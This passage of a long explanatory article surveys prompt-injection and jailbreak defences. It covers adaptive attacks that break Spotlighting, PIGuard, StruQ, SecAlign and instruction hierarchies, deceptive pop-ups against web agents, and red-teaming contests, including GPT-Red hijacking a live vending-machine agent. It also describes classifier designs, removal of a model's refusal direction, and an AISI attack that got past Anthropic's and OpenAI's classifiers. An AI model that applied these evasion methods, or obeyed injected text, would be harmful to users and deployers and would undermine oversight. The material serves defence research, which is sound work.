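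Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences do not make a model more robust. That holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate only from 100% to 99%. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting seems to have helped, though the researchers ran only one search per scenario and report that results vary a lot between runs. They expect a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

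Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks on its own and 39% with PIGuard in front of it. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks than PIGuard. Spotlighting did not reduce Gemini's task completion.

### People against automated search

The contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The contestants broke all of them, and the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. For a public product that thousands of strangers can probe, the contestants' combined result is more relevant than their individual results.

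Most individual submissions failed. For example, fewer than 1% of those against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini worked, but at least one attacker still broke the defence. A deployer who saw only the success rate per attempt would have thought the defence nearly perfect.

### Limits of the twelve-defence study

The researchers gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The search often needed little of its budget. When it succeeded, the median number of queries needed ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and model. An outsider can't normally send a company 50 test emails and watch how its assistant reacts to each, but he may be able to buy the same product and practise on that.

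The search also received each filter's confidence score, which showed whether a new wording was closer to getting past the filter. A deployer can hide that score, which would probably slow the attacker, but contestants also beat the filters with much less feedback. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but most of their published figures are for a single added defence.

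The study left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because injections were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers add that these designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that defences enforced outside the model have mostly been tested against fixed attacks, so their good scores need the same scrutiny. Still, there is more reason to expect a design that removes the attacker's influence over the plan to withstand new attacks than a filter that has only learned old ones.

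### Web agents and deceptive pop-ups

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Some agents see only screenshots, while others also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker shows the agent an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the session has expired. Its button opens a page the attacker controls or starts a download, and the link's address appears only in the underlying code. The attacker succeeds if the agent requests his file, types into his login form or grants his page a permission.

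The researchers built 180 such pages for each type of agent, using mock versions of ten real websites. They tested the pages unchanged, then let an attacking model revise each one up to ten times with feedback from the defence. They also tested pop-ups from an earlier benchmark, in which the malicious request is explicit. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded against agents that also receive the list of page elements.

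| Defence | Older pop-ups | New pages, unchanged | New pages, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 89% | |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70% | 74% |

All three defences had a perfect score on the older pop-ups. WARD-2B, a detector that examines the page, was nearly useless on new pages, even before anyone adapted them to evade it. SnapGuard did much better on the new pages, but mostly because plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger its check for unusually simple images. That protection largely disappeared once the attacker could revise the pages.

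Across all the defences, the adapted pages succeeded in about 92% of runs for both types of agent. This average is weak evidence of the effect of adaptation, because about 90% of the unchanged pages already worked against undefended agents, and most of the defences barely lowered that figure. The jump for SnapGuard is better evidence of what an adaptive attacker can do.

The results for the older pop-ups also depend on how success is defined. Without a defence, the agent tried to follow the planted instruction in 99% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in only 35%, mainly because it failed at goals with several steps, which a more capable agent might have completed.

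DeAction, which checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs with this type of agent. Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which reduced successful attacks to zero. But the retrained detector flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 39% for the other. They compare its results with the original detector's on the unchanged pages, so the zero probably also comes from a fixed test.

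The agent in these tests was a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a larger one might resist the attacks better. Pages that had worked against Qwen also succeeded, without further revision, in more than 80% of runs on each of two other fairly small models, whatever the defence.

### When the attacker improves

An adaptive test becomes a fixed one when its recorded attacks are reused on later models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

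They then built a stronger attacker, in which sixteen copies of a model work in pairs on the same scenario, share notes and study one another's best attempts, with 320 tries in total. Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant defending model. Attackers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker model, almost never succeeded against it within 150 tries. Attackers running on Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. Against three leading open-weight models, the attackers succeeded in 99% of scenarios.

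Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters and other protections that normally surround the model, so these results don't estimate how often a Gemini product loses data. The planted instructions were also only for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and models may be less likely to follow an instruction to send out a password. The comparison between attackers is still useful because it shows that the same model can look almost immune or fairly vulnerable, depending on who attacks it and for how long.

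### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. An injection that fails 99 times in 100 will therefore probably work at least once if an outsider emails it to the office assistant 100 times. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th email.

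Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack always works in 1% of scenarios and never works in the rest, repeating it does not raise the success rate. *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by the software company Weights & Biases of tests by the US AI Safety Institute, reports that repeating attacks raised average success from 57% to 80%. Two independent attempts with a 57% chance each would already succeed at least once 82% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much easier than others, and repetition helped less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

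An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 tries. If every try had the same chance of success, that figure would rise to about 26% after 320 tries. The measured figure was 34%. The gap could be partly luck, since the test had only 100 scenarios, but we would expect such a gap if later tries were better than earlier ones.

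### Layers that fail together

Deployers often hope to make up for weak defences by stacking them. If $A$ and $B$ are the events that the first and second layers miss an attack, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that have already passed the first. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. If the second layer misses 60% of what gets past the first, perhaps because both learned from the same examples, the pair misses 6%. If they have identical blind spots, the second layer adds nothing and the pair misses 10%.

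An adaptive attacker looks for text that passes both layers, which makes them more likely to fail on the same attack. The original 10% also no longer applies, because testers measured it on attacks he no longer uses. In one example, Nasr and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, a version of that model with extra training against injection, each with and without PIGuard.

| Configuration | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
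|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Extra training only (Meta SecAlign) | 5% | 96% |
| PIGuard only | 1% | 61% |
| Extra training and PIGuard | 0% | 64% |

Each layer looked excellent against the fixed attack, and the two together looked perfect. When the attacker searched for a working attack instead, the extra training added no measurable protection beyond PIGuard's, though it raised the median number of queries to a first success from 45 to 93.

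A second layer of defence is more likely to help if it fails for different reasons than the first. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations of a system that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This task was probably easier than PIGuard's, because a deployer can know in advance which secrets to protect but can't know what the next hostile instruction will look like.

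## Separating instructions from data

Software engineers solved a similar problem in databases years ago. Suppose the company's website lets visitors look up a supplier's phone number by name. A programmer can pass the visitor's text to the database in either of two ways:

```
run("SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
run("SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?", name)
```

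The first line pastes the visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the standard database language. If the text contains a quotation mark, the database reads it as the end of the name and treats whatever follows as part of the command. Searching for a supplier called O'Brien therefore breaks the lookup, and an attacker can add their own command after the quotation mark.

The second line is a parameterised query. The database interprets the command while the question mark is still an empty slot, then fills in the name. Nothing the visitor types can become a command, because the database has already finished interpreting commands by then. The programmer doesn't need to recognise or predict hostile text.

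### The NCSC's argument

NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning against the comparison in December 2025. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, worries that engineers who know the database attack will expect an equally complete fix. He is the centre's technical director for platforms research. His argument has four steps:

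1. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and this process makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.
2. Current models therefore enforce no security boundary between the two inside a prompt.
3. An attacker who gets text into the prompt may be able to steer the model, which makes it an "inherently confusable deputy".
4. Designers should therefore limit the consequences of a successful injection, mainly with deterministic controls, and should reconsider using a language model at all where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

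Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. For example, a file server that works for many people can attach the requester's identity to each request and check that person's permissions instead of its own. The office email assistant has no equivalent identity to check, because the model produces its tool calls from everything in the context window. Its call to send the bank details contains an address and an attachment, but no reliable record of whether the employee's words or the supplier's led to it.

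David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email would then have only the tools that the stranger could be trusted with. Developers don't need to determine whose words caused a tool call, because they assume the stranger's did.

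### What next-token prediction does and doesn't prove

Language models do predict the next token, but that alone does not make them "inherently confusable" about what is an instruction and what is data. Next-token prediction describes the form of a model's output, and a model can do a great deal of computation to produce each token. In principle, training could produce a next-token predictor that always continues a hostile email with an ordinary summary and never with the tool call the attacker wanted.

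The premise does show that nothing in the design guarantees this behaviour. An engineer can confirm from a database's code that a query parameter never reaches the part that interprets commands. Nobody can yet confirm anything similar from the billions of weights in a leading model, and tests cover only a tiny share of the texts an attacker could write.

Most of David C's wording fits this weaker conclusion. He writes that injection "may never be totally mitigated", and he presents the stronger claim as his opinion. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and treats it as known that nobody can prevent injection in the general case. A commenter on the post objected that the paper Schneier linked is about jailbreaks, and that an architecture that doesn't combine all tokens into a single undifferentiated stream might do better. The fact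 that models predict the next token is not enough to rule this out.

Even a better architecture would not settle how to treat text whose role depends on context. The programmer who writes a parameterised query knows in advance that the slot holds a name, but *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that a message "is not inherently an instruction or data", because the same email can be information in one context and a directive in another. A supplier might email to ask for a copy of an invoice. If an employee asks the assistant what the supplier wants, the request is information to report, but if she asks it to deal with the email, the request is an instruction to follow. An assistant that ignored every request in every email would be safe from injection but could not do much of its job.

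David C's advice holds despite both points because it depends only on the weaker conclusion. Without a guarantee, a designer whose assistant can send out bank details has enough reason to limit what the assistant can do.

### Marking the data

The easiest way to approximate a parameterised query is to label the untrusted text. In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed a set of labelling methods called Spotlighting. The deployer's software can put unusual marks around the supplier's email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole message in a scheme the model can decode. In the system prompt, the deployer explains the labelling and instructs the model not to obey anything labelled this way.

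In the original experiments on OpenAI's models, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little loss of usefulness. An attacker who knows the plain marks can write a closing mark and continue as though he were the deployer. A character between every word is much harder to escape, because the software also inserts it into the attacker's text. But the label is only more text in the context window, and nothing forces the model to act on it. In the adaptive tests, a determined search got past Spotlighting almost every time on some models and about half the time on others. Spotlighting adds little overhead and may stop careless attacks, so it is worth using where a failure would do little harm.

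### Structured queries and preference training

StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closer to the database fix. Designed by Chen, Piet and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, it divides the model's input into one section for instructions and another for data. Reserved tokens mark where each section starts, and ordinary software deletes those tokens from incoming data so that an outsider cannot forge a boundary. The developer also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data section contains a planted instruction and the correct answer does not follow it.

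Deleting the reserved tokens is a deterministic control that works whatever the attacker writes, but the rest of the defence depends on training. A database never parses a parameter for commands, whereas a model with StruQ processes both sections with the same network and has only learned to treat them differently. StruQ's developers reported that simple handwritten attacks almost never succeeded and that the model lost little or no usefulness, but automated searches with access to the model's internals still often succeeded. Nasr and colleagues later broke StruQ in every adaptive test.

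SecAlign, from an overlapping team, trains on pairs of answers. For an input $x$ with a planted instruction, the preferred answer $y_w$ does what the user asked and the rejected answer $y_l$ does what the attacker asked. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

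Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under the model before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the rejected answer becomes less likely. StruQ trains the model only on good answers, while SecAlign also trains it to make bad ones less likely.

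SecAlign's developers reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in the training data. But the training loss only measures behaviour on the training examples. An attack unlike those examples may still work, which fits the 96% success rate of adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign, a later and larger version.

### A hierarchy of authority

Spotlighting, StruQ and SecAlign divide text into two kinds. An instruction hierarchy has more levels and ranks them by authority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on one in 2024, and reported that GPT-3.5 became much more robust, including against types of attack absent from its training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a hierarchy as an ordered list of levels,

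$$H = (L_0, L_1, \dots, L_{k-1}),$$

where $L_0$ has the most authority. If an instruction at $L_j$ conflicts with one at $L_i$ and $i < j$, the model must follow $L_i$. If the two are compatible, it follows both. The paper uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and finally data and tool outputs. The model has to learn the right priority for each of the $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$ pairs.

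*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction hierarchy addresses jailbreaks and indirect injections with the same rule: lower-priority text must not override higher-priority instructions. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction overrides the system's instruction to be safe, and in an indirect injection, a tool's output overrides the user's instructions.

Training consists largely of examples in which instructions are made to conflict. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a separate model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model in training was rewarded for refusing the conflicting part of a request while still helping with the rest. Developers can also teach a model which instructions have more authority without making them conflict. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)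 describes tasks with constraints such as a length limit, which appeared in the developer's message 70% of the time and in the user's message otherwise. The model was rewarded for meeting the constraint only if it also addressed the user's request, because rewarding the constraint alone had led it to avoid the task.

The formal rule leaves a serious security gap because it covers only instructions that contradict each other. Suppose the supplier's email contains a hidden request for the company's bank details. If neither the deployer nor the employee has mentioned bank details, the request contradicts no explicit instruction, and under a literal reading of the rule the assistant would answer the employee's question and also send the details. To prevent this, a hierarchy must treat any instruction in a tool's output that goes beyond the user's request as a conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System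 Card* (2026) describes indirect injection in roughly those terms. The model then has to judge how far the user's request extends, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement by presenting the injected instruction as a necessary step.

Models also apply the hierarchy unreliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give a user's unsafe request more weight than the system's instruction against it. Developers also fix the set of source labels during training, usually fewer than five, and according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, it is unclear whether models can generalise to more. The office assistant would need more labels if it had to rank a colleague's file above a supplier's email, since both arrive as tool output.

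### Training against an automated attacker

The largest recent gains that developers report come from using better attacks in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. OpenAI used about as much computation for GPT-Red as for some of its largest training runs of this kind, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

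An early version found that text posing as the model's own reasoning worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. It works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also checked whether the improvement came only from the model refusing more or doing less, and reports that ordinary capabilities did not suffer.

GPT-Red successfully attacked a real product, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

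### The 2026 red-teaming competition

In the public competition mentioned earlier, attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results.

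Contestants planted text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a comment in a program or part of a web page. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The organisers had vendors switch off any filters around the models.

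After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Anthropic's three models had rates of 1.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5), 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5). General ability predicted these rates poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of graduate-level science, despite their different rates. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more.

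Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The number of successful attacks on each model also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

The contest included SecAlign, a Meta model trained against injection. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. SecAlign's training did not make up for whatever advantages the Claude and GPT models had. Contestants also submitted more than 56,000 attacks that used forged delimiters or similar fake structure, and about 4% of them worked.

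The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attack that works on a strong model may therefore work on many weaker ones.

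Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because real attackers rarely know as much about the conversation as the contestants did. In other respects the rates may be too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted as successes, because the rest failed other conditions, chiefly concealment. A thief who needs only one transfer may not care whether the victim notices afterwards. Stronger attackers would also have succeeded more often. When OpenAI reran the contest's scenarios against GPT-5.1, people succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%.

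### The rates developers publish

Newer models do better in their developers' tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and 3.77% of its indirect ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lowered the failure rate for indirect injections from 3.77% to 0.21% and failed on 0.01% of direct ones. OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach it used to produce the test attacks, so these scores may overstate its resistance to attacks produced in other ways.

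Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leads on a newer benchmark for indirect injection. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK institute and CAISI, and that it uses 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios. Schneier quotes these results for an attacker with up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
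| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. Anthropic helped build this benchmark, and its models rank highest on it. That doesn't make the results wrong, but OpenAI's own test ranks the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. Luna, which was the weakest model in the benchmark's table, had the lowest failure rate for indirect injection in OpenAI's test, at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and then Sol. These gaps are small and could be noise, but a deployer relying on OpenAI's test alone could have chosen Luna without knowing that it ranked last on the other benchmark.

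Older figures for Opus 4.5 vary just as much. It failed in 0.5% of attempts in the competition, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Failure rates also depend on the type of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections into documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 10.7% of the time on average, but four kinds of attack, including attempts to override its instructions or extract data, succeeded at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked far more often.

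The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser. If the scenarios were independent, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. Safeguards around the model also matter. VentureBeat gives the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 as 31.5% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them.

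New models are not always more robust than their predecessors. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's robustness score for connected apps fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.963 in the April 2026 system card.

### Lower risk, but no boundary

These numbers can be read as a sign that injection is becoming a manageable risk. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 19 attempts for a better-than-even chance of success at Sol's indirect failure rate and 330 at Astra's. Each attempt is another chance to catch the attacker, and David C advises deployers to watch for failed tool calls because attackers will probably need to refine their text. Differences between models also matter, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends comparing models to help users judge the risks of those they might adopt.

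The other reading is that any nonzero rate leaves the attacker a way in. If an attacker sends one hostile email to each of 1,000 employees, and each employee's assistant has an independent 0.2% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is $1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 86\%$. In practice the assistants share a model and would tend to fail together, so one wording might work on none of them and another on many. The attacker can also use a better model to write the emails. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon outperformed weaker attackers partly because it was better at rewording an injection so that the defending model did not treat it as suspicious.

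Published attack success rates are therefore useful for choosing between models, but a poor basis for deciding what a model may do. An employer might accept a 0.2% chance that a hostile email spoils a summary. The same chance that the assistant sends out the bank details is much harder to accept, especially when the attacker can try repeatedly. If that loss would be intolerable, an email alone should not be able to make the assistant send the details, however well its model scores.

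## Refusal training and classifiers

An assistant with no tools can still write a scam letter, which the employee who asked for it can copy and send himself. Denying the office assistant permission to send mail would stop it from emailing the bank details to a stranger, but it would not prevent this. When the text itself is harmful, the model has to decline to write it, or other software has to keep it from reaching the user. Developers do most of this work because they train the model and usually run the classifiers around it.

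### Teaching a model to refuse

A developer starts with a model that would help with almost anything, then fine-tunes it to decline harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, describe two weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. First, the training to refuse conflicts with the training to follow instructions, and an attacker can take advantage of that conflict. Second, the model can read many kinds of text, such as unusual encodings, that its safety training barely covered.

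Refusal also seems to depend on a surprisingly simple feature of the model's internals. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, summarise work by Arditi and colleagues, who averaged the activations at layer $l$ over harmful prompts ($\mu_l^h$) and over harmless ones ($\mu_l^b$), then subtracted:

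$$r_l = \mu_l^h - \mu_l^b.$$

In 13 open-weight chat models, adding a "refusal direction" to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones while leaving its general abilities intact. Anyone who has a model's parameters can therefore disable most of its refusals. Some jailbreaks suppress the same direction through the prompt alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compares refusal training with separate classifiers by replaying a sample of prompts from a red-teaming exercise. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% succeeded against a model trained to refuse. Adding a classifier on the input reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding a second on the output reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because the attackers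 had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were often harmless. They had also written the prompts for a model that already had refusal training, so the comparison understates how well that training works against less determined users.

### How written rules become a classifier

A classifier in this sense is a second model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list helps to stop the classifier from blocking everything that mentions chemicals. The lists become training data in five steps:

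1. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known styles of jailbreak.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
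5. The researchers add a pool of harmless text and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

To cover a new danger, they edit the lists and repeat the process.

The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer while the model is producing it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The user can therefore start reading immediately, without waiting for a check of the whole answer.

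Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One report at first seemed to meet that standard, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

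This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, with a longer list of allowed content and smaller classifiers, and tested it on automated attacks about chemical weapons. The attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%, by Anthropic's later count. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human effort went into attacking the prototype, not this version with the low refusal rate. Anthropic also reported later that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

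### Judging the question and the answer together

The first system classified inputs and outputs separately, and further testing found attacks that exploited this, since an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This worked better but cost 50% more to run.

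To cut the cost, they put a very cheap detector called a linear probe in front of the classifier. The protected model has to compute its activations anyway, and the probe reuses them. At token $t$ it estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ holds the activations from every layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$, as before, gives a value between 0 and 1. The probe is several orders of magnitude cheaper than even a small separate model.

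Training it is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. A conversation that ends with a recipe for a weapon may begin with a harmless greeting, and naive training would teach the probe to suspect greetings. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. They then weight each position's training error by

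$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that look harmless receive almost no weight, so the probe can pass the greeting and still learn from the recipe. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy weight and a heavy penalty.

In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

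Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, first row = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
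| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves money, adding only about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, nobody found a technique that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

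### Independent tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later broke Anthropic's classifiers with an automated attack, using only feedback on whether the system had blocked each message. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports results on biological misuse questions that were not used to develop the attack, with answers scored by how many specific technical details they contained. The average score against Anthropic's system rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the testers also used basic prompting techniques. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, the average score was 75.6%, and the attack took 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

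AISI needed months of research to develop the attack, and says a researcher at a leading company would need several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The test accounts were also exempt from bans, and both companies have since added protections against the attack. To get past the models' own refusals, AISI used a basic human-written jailbreak, and it found such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. This suggests that classifiers add a good deal of protection beyond refusal training.

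Jailbreaks differ in how much they reduce a model's capability. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. This gives some support to the argument, sometimes made by defenders of classifiers, that a successful jailbreak leaves the model too impaired to be dangerous. AISI's attack reduces capability far less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested it on three newer Claude models, which lost less than 5% of their capability. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got past the latest deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of cases.

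### JBShield and detectors that use activations

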